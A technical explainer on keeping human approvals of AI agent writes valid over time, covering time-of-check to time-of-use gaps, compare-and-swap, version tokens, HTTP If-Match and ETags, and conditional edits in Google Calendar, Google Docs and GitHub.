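# Conditional execution of approved agent writes: preconditions, version checks and compare-and-swap

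## Background: how a write can go wrong after it is approved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools, for example to edit a file, update a customer's record or change a setting on a live server. An organisation can require a person to approve a change before the agent makes it. Once approved, the change is called an approved write, and the runtime (the ordinary program around the model, which runs its tool calls and displays the approval requests) carries it out seconds or days later. In the meantime, other people and programs may change the same record. One remedy is a precondition, which is a condition sent with the write. If it is false at the moment of writing, the database or service refuses the write. Engineers worked out the idea for processors and databases in the 1970s and 1980s.

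Suppose a shop's agent proposes to cut the price of a product from 50 to 45.

| Time | Event | Stored price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads the price | 50 |
| 9:10 | A person sees the proposal, "50 to 45" | 50 |
| 9:20 | A colleague, working separately, sets a new price | 40 |
| 9:30 | The person approves the proposal | 40 |
| 9:31 | The runtime writes 45 | 45 |

The person approved a price cut, but the shop's price went up. Nothing malfunctioned, and everyone acted sensibly on the figures they had.

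The check-use gap is the time between looking at a state and acting on it, during which the state can change. For this approval, the gap runs from 9:10, when the person sees the price, to 9:31, when the write happens, if the approval screen fetched the current price. If the screen only repeated what the agent had read at 9:00, the gap is 31 minutes long. The click at 9:30 does not shorten it. A runtime that reads the database at the moment of the click to record "the state at approval" will record 40, a number the person never saw.

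Security writers call the resulting fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. MITRE lists it as *CWE-367* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the term to agents, where the check and the use happen in separate tool calls. They reviewed 66 multi-step tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office settings, and judged that in 56 of them a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could change in between. Those tasks had no approval step, and waiting for a person to approve a call lengthens the gap.

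Two things went wrong at 9:31. One was that the colleague's change disappeared, which is known in databases as a lost update. Jepsen's reference page *P4 (Lost Update)* describes how this happens. One party reads a version of an object, a second party writes to the object, and the first then writes based on what it read earlier. Many cases are easy to spot afterwards. If two parties read the same version and both wrote, and neither had seen the other's write, one of the writes is lost.

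The other casualty was the approval. A stale approval is one given for a state that has since changed in a way that matters to the decision. The two faults often arrive together, but either can occur alone. Had the colleague set the price to 48, the write would have buried that edit and still been a cut, much as the approver intended. Had the colleague left the price alone and marked the product as covered by a supplier's minimum-price contract, no update would be lost and the approval would be stale all the same. (Rewording the proposal as "take 5 off" does not help much. It keeps the colleague's cut and produces 35, a price that nobody chose.)

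### Reading again, and locking

The runtime could read the price again at 9:31 and write only if it is still 50. This would stop the write in the example, because the second read returns 40. But the read and the write are still separate operations, so a colleague's edit can land between them.

The new gap is much shorter. Suppose people edit this price at random moments, on average once per eight-hour working day. The chance that at least one edit falls inside a gap of length *g* is 1 − e^(−λ*g*), where λ is the rate of edits. That is about 4% for the 21 minutes between seeing and writing, and about 63% for an approval that waits a full working day. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of dependent tool calls into single tools, which removed the model's reasoning step between them and cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The chance of an accidental collision on this price in 0.07 seconds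 is roughly one in 400,000. They describe the merged calls as atomic, meaning that each happens as one step that no other write can interrupt. But because a gap of 0.07 seconds remains, the merged calls seem to be two operations run very close together, which is harmless only if nobody else writes in that time.

A one-in-400,000 risk may be acceptable for a quiet record that only honest colleagues edit. But real writes do not arrive at random, since scheduled jobs run on the hour and an attacker picks the moment. A busy system also makes millions of writes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the worst case on a PostgreSQL database by making a competing writer write exactly between the second read and the write. The re-read then let through unsafe writes as often as no check at all. MITRE advises programmers against checking before use, partly because the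 check gives a "false sense of security". Making the check part of the write itself closes the gap.

Locking also closes the gap between approval and execution. A lock reserves a record for one party, and anyone else who wants to change it has to wait. If the runtime had locked the price at 9:00, the colleague could not have set it to 40 at 9:20, and the approved write would have done what the person expected.

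The drawback is that a human decision now blocks other people's work. Herlihy (1991), in *Wait-Free Synchronization*, objected to locks even among programs, because a process that stalls while holding a lock also stalls every process waiting for it. He had in mind delays such as a page fault, where a processor waits for data from disk. A person who goes to lunch with an approval request open causes a far longer delay. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a writer that ran into a locked row gave up after 250 milliseconds, much less time than a person takes to decide.

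Systems that do lock records for people therefore tend to put a time limit on the lock or let someone override it. *REST, the Lost Update Problem, and the Sneakernet Test* (Megginson, 2007) pointed out that the original problem then returns. Web engineers had discussed the same issue in May 1999 on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body. Jim Whitehead observed that locks help prevent lost updates but don't help detect them, so an editing program needs a version check in any case, and Nielsen (1999) agreed. A few days later, Nielsen and LaLiberte (1999) published *Editing the Web*, which described a way for several people to edit a web page without locking it, relying on detection alone.

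Holding a lock while someone decides whether to approve a write is impractical, but a database may well lock the row for the fraction of a millisecond that a conditional write takes.

### Compare-and-swap

Compare-and-swap is the smallest operation that puts the check inside the write. It takes a location, the value the caller expects to find there, and a new value.

```
compare_and_swap(location, expected, new):
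    do the following as one indivisible step:
        current = value stored at location
        if current == expected:
            store new at location
        return current
```

In the shop, the runtime would call `compare_and_swap(price, 50, 45)` at 9:31. The stored price is 40, so the operation changes nothing and returns 40. From that value, the runtime can detect that the write failed and read the current price. The comparison and the store happen in one step, so no other writer can change the price between them.

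IBM introduced compare-and-swap as a processor instruction for its System/370 computers in February 1973 (Padegs, 1981, *System/360 and Beyond*), along with support for several processors sharing one memory. The older System/360 had only test-and-set, which inspected a single bit and set it to one. Herlihy later ranked operations by strength, measured as the number of processes that can use them to agree on a single value without ever waiting for one another. Plain reads and writes work for only one process, test-and-set works for two, and compare-and-swap works for any number. Each process tries to replace an empty value with its own proposal, the first succeeds, and the rest read the winning value. Programmers can therefore use compare-and-swap and ordinary memory to build a version of any shared data structure in which no process has to wait for a slower one.

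Larger systems use the same pattern. For example, HTTP's If-Match header makes a server apply a change only if the stored document is still the version the client names.

### When the old value comes back

Compare-and-swap tests only whether the current value equals the expected one, so it can miss changes that were later reversed. If the colleague in the example instead sets the price to 40 at 9:20 and back to 50 at 9:25, the comparison with 50 at 9:31 succeeds and the write goes through, although the record has changed twice since the person looked at it. Programmers call this the ABA problem because the value goes from A to B and back to A.

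The ABA problem first appeared in connection with IBM's compare-and-swap instruction. *ABA Prevention Using Single-Word Instructions* (Michael, 2004) explains it with a linked list, a chain of items in which each one holds the address of the next. The list is A, B, C. One process starts to remove A. It reads that A is on top and B is next, and is then delayed. Meanwhile, another process removes A, removes B, and puts A back, leaving A, C. The first process resumes, compares the top of the list with A, finds a match, and makes B the new top. This corrupts the list, because B is no longer in it.

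IBM's fix was to store a counter beside the value, raise it with every change, and compare both together. The counter is a version token: a number, hash or opaque string that changes whenever the stored state changes. A precondition that the token is still the one recorded earlier is a version check. With version numbers, the revised price example looks like this:

| Time | Price | Version | Is the price still 50? | Is the version still 7? |
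|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | 50 | 7 | yes | yes |
| 9:20 | 40 | 8 | no | no |
| 9:25 | 50 | 9 | yes | no |

At 9:31 a comparison of values lets the write through and a comparison of versions refuses it. Which of these does an approval need?

There is a good case for comparing values. If the person approved a change from 50 to 45 and the price is 50, the write will make exactly the change they saw on the screen. If the colleague mistyped a price and corrected it five minutes later, refusing the write is a false block, a refusal caused by a change that doesn't affect the grounds for the write. Someone then has to review the write again unnecessarily. A version number may also cover the whole record, so correcting a spelling in the product description will raise it too. Even for shared-memory programming, Michael thought that a rule of "nobody has written here since" was usually much stricter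 than necessary.

The way the linked list broke is a reason to compare versions. The first process wrongly took the address A as a sign that the rest of the list was unchanged, with B still in second place. A price can mislead in the same way. Perhaps the colleague tried 40, saw the product sell at a loss, and put the price back with a note that it must not go below 48. The price is the same as before, but the reasons for cutting it are gone, which the person who approved the cut at 9:30 would surely have wanted to know.

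Comparing values is enough, and avoids needless refusals, when the compared value contains everything the decision was based on. When the value stands in for facts that nobody listed, a version check is safer, but it only detects changes that update the version token. For example, a row's version number stays the same when the supplier's contract changes in another table. A condition check is a middle course that tests only the facts it names, such as "the price is 50 and no minimum-price note exists". Its weakness is that somebody has to think of the right facts beforehand.

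### Optimistic concurrency control

Version checks are a form of optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson (1981) named in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*. They studied database transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that together leave the data consistent. Databases of the time mostly relied on locks. Kung and Robinson pointed out that locks required bookkeeping even for transactions that only read, risked deadlock (two transactions each waiting for the other), and had to be held until a transaction finished in case it needed to undo its work. Their main objection was that locking may be necessary only in the worst case. For example, if two processes work at the same speed on *n* objects and each picks one at random each time, they need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions.

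"On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control" (Kung and Robinson, 1981) proposed letting transactions run without locks, in three phases. In the read phase, a transaction can read any data and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks whether other transactions have interfered. If they have not, the write phase makes the private copies public.

The simplest form of validation uses a counter that goes up by one each time a transaction finishes writing. A transaction notes the counter when it starts (*s*) and again when it has done its reading (*f*), and the system keeps a list of the objects it has read, *R*. For every transaction *t* that finished in between, the system also has the list of objects which that transaction wrote, *W*ₜ. The transaction passes if

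*W*ₜ ∩ *R* = ∅ for every *t* with *s* < *t* ≤ *f*,

that is, if nobody has written to anything it read. Validation and writing take place inside one protected section, so that no other transaction can finish between them. In the shop, the agent's transaction has read the price and the colleague's has written it. The lists overlap and validation fails. It would fail in the 50-40-50 case as well, since the rule looks at which objects somebody wrote and never at their values.

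This part applies to approvals almost unchanged. The agent's reading and the person's deliberation together form a very long read phase, the precondition is the validation, and the write follows in the same step. Kung and Robinson calculated that in a large database index with 10,000 leaf pages, one insertion would spoil another simultaneous one with a probability below 0.0007. If a thousand other insertions happen while a person thinks, and each independently carries that much risk, the chance of a conflict rises to about one half. Because the system can keep only a limited number of old write lists, a transaction with a very long read phase would fail validation and start again. Kung and Robinson accepted this because they assumed it would be very rare, but long read phases are normal with approvals. A version token stored with the record removes the need to keep old write lists, because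 comparing two numbers takes the same work after a week as after a second.

The recovery method does not carry over. When validation fails, their system restarts the transaction automatically, losing only a little machine time. IBM's *System/370 Principles of Operation* (1987) describes the same kind of automatic retry at the processor level. Two processors both read 16 from a shared counter, and both want to add one. Processor A swaps in 17. Processor B's swap fails because the counter no longer holds 16, so B takes the 17 returned by the failed instruction, adds one, tries again and stores 18. Both additions are counted, and no person has to approve the retry.

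The loop is correct because "add one" is right whatever the counter holds, but "set the price to 45" is right only for some current prices. After its first attempt failed, a runtime that copied the loop would read the current price of 40 and send `compare_and_swap(price, 40, 45)`. This call would succeed and raise the price, repeating the original accident. The person never saw the price of 40, so the old approval does not cover the new call. A retry is only safe to automate if the person approved something that still applies to the new state, such as "45, provided that this is a cut".

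### After a refusal

A refused write leaves the data correct but the work unfinished, so the conflict still has to be handled. Nielsen predicted in 1999 that detecting conflicts would cause trouble where the two versions cannot be merged, or where updates run automatically with no human to resolve them. An agent's approved write often cannot be merged with the other version, but a human is available to resolve the conflict.

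The runtime can ask that person to approve the write again. Megginson suggested showing both versions side by side, but for an approval it is more useful to show what has changed since the person last looked. For example, the price was 50 when you approved a change to 45, but a colleague has since set it to 40, so writing 45 would now raise it. The second approval needs its own version token, taken from the state on the new screen, because a new check-use gap opens as soon as the person starts reading. If the record changes every few minutes, the person may never catch up. Kung and Robinson had the same problem with transactions, which they called starvation, and solved it with a lock. After repeated failures, the transaction runs once more while everything else waits. An approval system could similarly reserve the one record for a minute or two during the final look, which would be much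 less disruptive than locking it from the start.

Alternatively, the agent can read the new price, reconsider what it was trying to achieve, and revise its plan, perhaps proposing 38. The person then doesn't have to answer a question about a proposal that no longer makes sense, and an agent can reread the data faster than a human can. But the revised plan is a new proposal, so it needs a new approval unless it stays within limits the person has already accepted.

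The runtime can also drop the action. If the purpose of the cut was to get below a competitor's price of 46, the colleague has already done that, and asking anyone about 45 would waste their time. The person who clicked "approve" at 9:30 still needs to be told that the write did not happen, or they will go on believing that the price is 45.

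## The web's conditional write: ETags and If-Match

An agent that changes a price or a customer's record often does so over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to communicate with web servers. HTTP has had a conditional write, If-Match, since the late 1990s. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) sets out the current rules. This Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, usually called RFC 9110, replaced nine older documents, including the one on conditional requests (RFC Editor, 2022).

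A resource is whatever a web address identifies, such as one product in a shop. A representation is a copy of the resource's state in some format, such as JSON for programs or HTML for people. GET fetches a representation, PUT replaces the stored state with the state the client sends, and PATCH changes part of it. The server can send an entity tag (ETag) with a representation. The ETag is a short quoted string that serves as the version token.

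### The exchange, step by step

In the shop, the runtime fetches the product at 9:10 to fill the approval screen.

```
GET /products/123 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
ETag: "7"

{"name": "Desk lamp", "price": 50}
```

The screen shows the change from 50 to 45, and the runtime stores the tag "7" with the proposal. The person approves at 9:30. At 9:31 the runtime sends the write with the tag in the If-Match field.

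```
PUT /products/123 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/json
If-Match: "7"

{"name": "Desk lamp", "price": 45}
```

If nobody has touched the product, the server stores the new price and replies with the tag of the new version.

```
HTTP/1.1 204 No Content
ETag: "8"
```

If the colleague set the price to 40 at 9:20, the current tag no longer matches. The server leaves the price at 40 and replies:

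```
HTTP/1.1 412 Precondition Failed
```

The server runs its ordinary checks first, such as whether the client has permission, and tests the condition just before carrying out the write. If the request would have failed anyway, the server ignores the condition and returns the other error. A 403 Forbidden at 9:31 therefore doesn't show whether the price changed. HTTP also has a 409 Conflict code for requests that clash with the current state of the resource. A server can return it to a client that sent no condition, and should include enough detail for a user to recognise the cause. A bare 412 means only that the client's condition was false, so the runtime has to fetch the product to find out what changed.

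If the reply to its PUT is lost, the runtime can send the same request again, and the condition stops it from overwriting anything newer. But if the first attempt succeeded, the stored tag is now "8", so the second attempt fails with a 412 that looks exactly like one caused by a colleague's edit. RFC 9110 lets servers avoid this by returning success when the requested change appears to be in place already. That is convenient for someone saving a document, but a colleague may have made the same change independently, and the approval log would then credit the agent with it. The problem is worse for shared counters, because if two clients both read 16 and both try to store 17, the second may get a success reply even though the counter has missed one of the additions. For resources like that, RFC 9110 advises servers to return 412 whenever the condition fails.

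### Strong and weak tags

An ETag is an opaque string that the client stores and sends back without interpreting. The server can generate it from a revision number, a hash of the content, or a timestamp finer than a second, and this choice affects whether the check catches the ABA problem. If a price goes from 50 to 40 and back, the revision number will have changed, but a content hash will have returned to its earlier value, so the write will succeed. RFC 9110 allows both methods, and the client can't tell from the string which one the server uses. If an approval should lapse whenever anyone writes to the record, the server has to count revisions.

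A strong ETag changes whenever the content that GET would return changes. A weak one, which the server marks with the prefix W/, may stay the same through changes that the server's owner considers unimportant. For example, a weather report may change every second, and a weak tag lets caches keep using a slightly outdated copy. Caches use the If-None-Match field to fetch a page only if its tag has changed. A contributor to the working group thread *ETags, If-Match and database versions* contrasted this with If-Match, which is for optimistic locking.

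If-Match uses strong comparison, which succeeds only if the two tags are identical and neither is weak, so W/"7" does not match W/"7". If a runtime receives a weak tag and sends it back in If-Match, the server will refuse the write every time, even if nobody has edited the record.

A tag that ignores minor changes would block fewer approved writes, but it could also miss changes that matter to the approver, because the server's owner chose what to ignore with caches in mind. If the shop's tag ignored the stock count, a sale at 9:15 would not block the price cut. The approver may well care about the stock, since a shop with two lamps left has little reason to make them cheaper.

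Strong tags can instead block writes that should go through. The compressed and uncompressed copies of a product need different strong tags, so the server wrongly blocks a write if the runtime read one copy and the server checks its tag against the other's. A software update can block many writes at once. If a new version of the server adds a field to every product's JSON, every strong tag must change, and all the approvals waiting at that moment would fail, although nobody had edited a product.

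### Other conditions, and requiring one

A client can send `If-Match: *` instead of a specific tag. This condition is true if the product exists, so it prevents an approved price change from recreating a deleted product, but it does not detect edits to the product.

`If-None-Match: *` is useful for creating new records because it allows a write only if nothing exists at the address. Suppose the agent proposes a page for a new lamp at /products/124, and a colleague creates a different product at that address before the agent's write is approved. With this condition, the server returns 412 and keeps the colleague's product, which a plain PUT would have replaced.

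Some servers supply a modification date but no ETag. The client can return the date in If-Unmodified-Since, and the write goes ahead if the stored date is the same or earlier. HTTP dates have a resolution of one second, so if two edits fall within the same second and the runtime reads the product between them, both versions carry the same date and the second edit goes unnoticed. For an approval that waits all day, a restored backup is probably the bigger risk. Restoring yesterday's copy can move the date backwards, and an earlier date satisfies the condition even though the record has changed. Servers must also ignore the field if the date is malformed or if they have no modification date for the resource, and then the write happens unconditionally.

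All of these conditions depend on the client sending them. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) lets a server reject an unconditional write with 428 Precondition Required, and the server should explain how to resubmit it. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, an interface standard from the Welsh health service, requires this response when If-Match is missing. But Nottingham and Fielding made the code optional and warned clients not to rely on it. It also detects only a missing condition, so a client that sends the wrong tag can still get through.

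### Which read supplies the tag

Suppose the colleague changed the price to 40 at 9:20. What happens at 9:31 depends on where the runtime got its tag.

| Source of the tag | Tag sent | Server's response | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9:10 read that filled the approval screen | "7" | 412 | 40 |
| A new read at 9:30, when the person clicks | "8" | success | 45 |
| A new read at 9:31, just before the write | "8" | success | 45 |
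| No tag | none | success, or 428 if the server requires a condition | 45, or 40 |

The last-minute read is an easy mistake to make, because a programmer who learns that If-Match needs the current ETag may simply fetch it just before the PUT. The check then covers only the fraction of a second between the GET and the PUT, and misses any edit made in the previous 21 minutes. The code can still look right in testing, where an edit between the two requests occasionally produces a 412. The server cannot detect the mistake, because a request with the tag "8" is the same whether or not anyone has looked at version 8.

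The tag therefore has to come from the same response as the values on the screen. The runtime should store the tag, the values and the web address together, because an ETag distinguishes only between versions of one resource. A server that counts revisions will give the tag "7" to many products, and a tag from the wrong product could match by accident.

A write can also undo someone else's change if the agent prepared it from an older version than the one the person saw. Suppose the agent reads version 6 of a product at 9:00, and at 9:05 someone corrects a misspelling in the name. The screen at 9:10 shows version 7, and the person approves the new price. At 9:31 the runtime sends the record the agent prepared at 9:00, which has the new price and the old name, with the tag "7". The tag is current and matches the version the person saw, but the write still undoes the correction because PUT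 replaces the whole record. The runtime can prevent this by comparing the tag from the agent's read with the current tag before it shows the screen, and having the agent prepare the change again if they differ. Or it can send a PATCH that contains only the price.

One approval may also cover several writes to the same record. The first write changes the record's tag, so the second would fail if it still used the tag of the version the person reviewed. If the server's reply to the first write includes the new tag, the runtime can use it for the second, because it identifies the version the person saw plus a change they approved. If the reply has no tag, the runtime has to fetch the record again and check that it contains what the first write should have produced, because the fetched tag may belong to a version that includes someone else's edit.

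### Servers that ignore the condition

In January 2025, Kistler (2025), of Microsoft, wrote to the IETF's HTTP mailing list that many servers did not support conditional requests, and asked which error those servers should return when they received one. Reschke (2025), an editor of RFC 9110, thought 501 Not Implemented sounded reasonable. Fielding, another editor, said that a server ignores optional fields it does not support, and that nothing in the specification enforces compliance.

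This is hard to reconcile with RFC 9110, under which a server that receives If-Match "MUST evaluate" it before performing the request. Kistler pointed out that a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement in IETF documents, and Nottingham, the third editor, also saw an apparent contradiction in a message that Reschke quoted. Thomson (2025) suggested that the rule probably has an implicit "if you choose to support this condition" attached. Tarreau (2025) added that servers written before these fields existed silently ignore them but still comply with the standards of their time. Support can even vary within one server, which may ignore If-Match for any resource that it gives no ETag, although a strict server could return 412 instead (Strauss, 2025).

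When asked whether a server could safely ignore If-Match, Reschke replied that this would be bad when a client was fetching part of a file, "Not to mention PUT". If a server ignores the condition on an approved write, it could overwrite the colleague's price and report success. Kistler had concluded a few days earlier that a 200 reply seemed to give the client no assurance that the server had respected the condition.

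A server that returns ETags may not check them on writes, because it may produce them only for caches. A developer can find out by sending a write with a deliberately wrong tag in If-Match and looking for a 412 response. The test needs a disposable record, in case the write goes through. It also needs to request a real change, because a server is allowed to report success when the requested values are already in place. The result applies only to the kind of resource tested, and it may change when the server's software changes.

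### What a successful check leaves out

Under RFC 9110, the server tests the condition "just before" it performs the write, which is weaker than doing both in one step. If a server program reads the stored tag, compares it, and then updates the database separately, another write can still occur in the short gap before the update, just as it can when a client re-reads the resource before writing.

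The gap between the test and the write is longer when the server queues the write. The server may then reply 202 Accepted, which means it has accepted the request but not finished it. If the shop's server tests the tag at 9:31, replies 202, and applies price changes in a batch at midnight, the test won't catch edits made in between. HTTP can't send a second status code later, so the runtime also needs another way to learn whether the write happened.

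An ETag also identifies only one representation of one resource, so, like a row's version number, it does not change when the supplier's contract changes. The same product may also appear at two addresses, as a web page for staff and as JSON for programs, each with its own ETag. If the person reviewed the web page and the runtime writes to the JSON address, the page's ETag can't be used for that write. Fetching an ETag from the JSON address just before the write would repeat the mistake described above.

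### Agentic State Transfer

*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes stricter rules for records that people and automated clients edit through several addresses. The July 2026 text is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF working group document, and it has no standing as a standard. Its "Best Current Practice" label is the status Jurkovikj intends it to reach. The draft expires on 28 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it first.

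The central idea is the concurrency domain, the complete set of values and write paths that one precondition protects. It must include everything that could make the client's write unsafe if it changed, and any state that affects who is authorised to make the write. For the price cut, that means the price and the supplier's minimum-price contract, even if they are in different tables. As with a condition check, someone has to work out what belongs in the set.

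Making the domain too large is also a problem, because irrelevant changes then block the write. Suppose the domain contains 20 values and people edit each of them as often as the price. The chance that at least one changes during the 21 minutes between the screen and the write is 1 − e^(−20 × 21/480), or about 58%, compared with 4% for the price alone. If only the price matters to the approver, more than half of all attempts end in a false block.

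The simpler of Jurkovikj's two ways to protect a domain uses ordinary ETags. One address holds the complete state, and every protected write must go there with that address's own strong ETag. The staff web page would refuse the write with 405 Method Not Allowed and should link to the right address.

The other way adds a second tag, the Semantic-ETag, which identifies the underlying state and not a particular copy of it. Jurkovikj defines it in a companion draft that leaves ETag and If-Match unchanged. The shop's two addresses would return these tags:

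```
/products/123        ETag: "html-52"   Semantic-ETag: "state-7"
/api/products/123    ETag: "json-18"   Semantic-ETag: "state-7"
```

A person can now review the web page while the runtime writes to the JSON address with `If-Semantic-Match: "state-7"`. A software update that reformats the JSON changes "json-18" but can leave "state-7" alone, so it need not invalidate every pending approval. However, existing servers do not recognise the new field and may ignore it. Jurkovikj therefore forbids clients to rely on it unless they know that the server enforces it for that resource and method.

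In both modes, the server must return a 428 for a write that has no condition or only an asterisk, since an asterisk does not identify any version.

The server must compare the token, make the change and publish the new token as one atomic step. Jurkovikj applies this to every program that can change the data, including background workers, scheduled jobs and administrators' tools. This is probably the hardest rule to follow in an existing system. If a nightly job that the web server's developers overlooked updates prices directly in the database without changing the version number, the tag stays at "7" and a stale approval passes, even if the server's own code is correct.

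For queued writes, the server has three choices. It can change the stored state before it replies 202 and postpone only the outside effects, such as emails. It can reserve the matching version until the write happens, which amounts to a lock and is awkward if the queue is long. Or it can test the token again, atomically, when it makes the change. If that test fails, the server must not write, and it must report the failure through a status page or an equivalent channel. The runtime has to check that channel before it tells the approver that the price is now 45.

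Jurkovikj also changed the rule on where the token comes from. Under the previous version from May, *HTTP Profile for Synchronized Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a client began a write by getting the current ETag with GET or HEAD. HEAD returns a resource's header fields without its content, so a client could follow the procedure without looking at the state it was about to overwrite. Since July, the client must hold the token of the state "against which the mutation was constructed".

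The ban on blind retries follows the same reasoning. When a server refuses a write, its 412 response may include the current token. A careless client could resend the same write with that token, repeating the mistake of the automatic compare-and-swap loop. Jurkovikj forbids this unless the operation's specification guarantees that a blind retry is safe. Otherwise, the client must first read the current state and reconcile its intended change with it. A server cannot enforce the ban, because a careless client's retry is identical to one from a client that read the new state carefully.

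A client can follow these rules and still act on a stale approval. After the 412, the agent might fetch the product, decide that 45 still suits its plan, and write it with the new token. Jurkovikj lists asking a human as one possible response to a 412, alongside merging, reapplying the change and giving up. For approved writes, the runtime's developer therefore has to require a new approval after a 412.

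## Calendars, documents and code hosting: refuse the write or merge it

Google Calendar uses HTTP's conditional write almost unchanged. Google's *Get specific versions of resources* explains that every event has an ETag, which a program can send back in the optional If-Match header when it updates or deletes the event.

Google's sample code also shows how to handle the refusal. The program pauses while someone edits an event's description, then tries to change the title and gets a 412. It fetches the latest version, applies the new title and retries with the new ETag, up to a fixed number of attempts. The event ends up with both the new title and the new description.

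This loop is risky for an approved write. Suppose a person approves moving Tuesday's 3 pm meeting to Room 4, and a colleague then moves the meeting to Wednesday. Code copied from the sample would put "Room 4" on the Wednesday meeting, even though another team may be using the room then. The sample does include a comment that programmers may want more complex logic to resolve conflicts.

The ETag covers one event, so it doesn't change when someone else books Room 4 through a different event. An event also includes its guests' replies, so a guest who accepts the invitation while the write awaits approval will probably cause the write to be refused, even though the reply doesn't affect the choice of room.

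### Google Docs: two ways to handle a changed document

Programs edit a Google Doc by sending a batch of changes, which the server applies together or not at all. The batch can include a `writeControl` object containing the revision ID that the program received when it read the document. If the ID is in the `requiredRevisionId` field, the server refuses the batch when anyone has modified the document since that revision. If the ID is in `targetRevisionId`, the server merges the batch with the collaborators' changes.

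Suppose a shop's returns policy begins with this paragraph, in revision r7:

> Customers can return a lamp within 30 days. They pay the postage.

An agent proposes changing 30 days to 60, and a person reviews the change at 9:10 and approves it. The API identifies text by its position in the document, and "30" occupies positions 36 and 37. The runtime therefore sends:

```
{
  "requests": [
    {"deleteContentRange": {"range": {"startIndex": 36, "endIndex": 38}}},
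    {"insertText": {"location": {"index": 36}, "text": "60"}}
  ],
  "writeControl": {"requiredRevisionId": "r7"}
}
```

If a colleague edits the document at 9:20, the outcome depends on the edit and on which field the runtime used.

| Colleague's edit | With `requiredRevisionId` | With `targetRevisionId` |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a spelling on another page | Refused | 60 days, and the spelling stays corrected |
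| Changes "Customers" to "All customers" | Refused | "All customers can return a lamp within 60 days. They pay the postage." |
| Changes "They pay" to "We pay" | Refused | "Customers can return a lamp within 60 days. We pay the postage." |
| Changes "30" to "14" | Refused | Depends on how the server resolves the conflict |

In the first two cases the merged document is what the person approved, and the refusal is a false block.

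The third is harder. The person agreed to a 60-day return window when customers paid the postage, and the colleague agreed to pay the postage on returns within 30 days. The merged policy gives customers 60 days and free postage, which is more generous than either of them intended. A text merge detects no conflict because the two edits changed different words.

In the fourth case, both edits delete "30" and insert another number. A merge that kept both insertions would produce "1460 days". If the server kept only the 14, it would report success even though the approved change was lost. Keeping only the 60 would discard the colleague's edit. Google leaves the choice to the server and warns that "your changes may be altered with respect to collaborator changes".

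The argument for merging is that people already edit shared documents this way. Google suggests thinking of a program that uses `targetRevisionId` as another collaborator. But human collaborators can watch each other's changes appear and react to them, whereas the person who approved the agent's edit has probably moved on. The server's reply doesn't contain the merged text, so the runtime has to fetch the document again to show the approver the result. By then, other people may have read the merged text, which matters more for a policy that staff are already quoting to customers than for a draft.

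A revision ID also usually works as a merge target for only several minutes, and for less time in a busy document. After that the server returns a 400 error, and Google advises fetching the latest version and trying again. A write that waits hours for approval will therefore usually fail even in merge mode. An out-of-date `requiredRevisionId` also produces a 400, according to Google's *Class WriteControl*. Since 400 is HTTP's general code for a bad request, the runtime can't determine from the code alone whether the document has changed or the request was malformed.

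Both fields are optional, and leaving them out is worse than choosing either. The server then applies the edits to the latest revision at the positions given. After the colleague's change to "All customers", everything in the sentence has moved four places to the right, and the batch produces:

> All customers can return a lamp wit60n 30 days. They pay the postage.

### Fewer false blocks without a blind merge

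When many people are editing a document, refusing a write after any change blocks many writes unnecessarily. Suppose collaborators make one edit every two minutes on average, and an approval takes five minutes. The chance of at least one edit in that time is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. If the document has 50 paragraphs and edits fall on them evenly, the chance that someone edits the paragraph the agent wants to change is only about 5%. Nearly all the refusals would be false blocks if the rest of the document doesn't matter to the decision.

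The runtime can build a condition check out of `requiredRevisionId`. After the server refuses an edit, the runtime fetches the document again and compares the paragraph with the text the person saw. If they are identical, it works out the new positions and resends the edit with the new revision ID. Using the new ID is acceptable because the runtime has checked that the paragraph still matches what the person approved, and the server refuses the edit if anything changes between the comparison and the write. If the procedure takes a second, another edit interferes less than 1% of the time, and the runtime can repeat the procedure.

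This handles the first case in the table and sends the other three back to the person. It still blocks the write unnecessarily in the "All customers" case, because the comparison can't distinguish a harmless rewording from one that changes the policy. The check also misses a contradictory sentence elsewhere in the document, such as a new line on page 3 that excludes lamps from the policy.

Google Docs also has a `SUGGEST` mode, which adds the agent's edits as suggestions that a person can accept or reject inside the document, next to the current text. If a colleague has changed who pays the postage, the person sees the new sentence when they decide, so the gap shrinks to the time between looking and clicking. But the API includes a request that accepts suggestions, so the runtime has to stop the agent from accepting its own.

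### GitHub: a hash for a file, a hash for a branch

GitHub stores software projects and their history. A commit is a saved set of changes, a branch is a line of commits, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub's version tokens are hashes, which GitHub calls SHAs after the method that computes them.

A program that updates or deletes a file through GitHub's API must send the file's blob SHA, a hash of its contents. In GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents*, the `sha` field is optional only for new files. None of the other services here makes its check compulsory. The check covers only the file being edited, so if a colleague renames a function in another file, an approved edit that calls the function by its old name still goes through. The check also misses an edit that someone has since reversed, because identical contents have the same hash.

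GitHub also warns that parallel requests to write and delete files conflict and produce errors, so a runtime has to send approved changes one after another. If it sends several at once, it may get errors unrelated to a stale approval.

A request to merge a pull request on GitHub can include a `sha` field with the hash of the proposed branch's latest commit (its head). If someone has pushed another commit since the review, the merge fails with a 409. A commit's hash also depends on the commits before it, so the check detects a line that someone added and then removed in a later commit, which a blob SHA would miss.

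The head identifies only one side of the merge. GitHub refuses the merge if the proposal has changed since the review, but if the branch that receives it has changed, GitHub combines the two. As with the returns policy, two sets of edits can combine without a textual conflict and still not work together. Software teams can run automated tests on the combined code, but a returns policy has no such safeguard.

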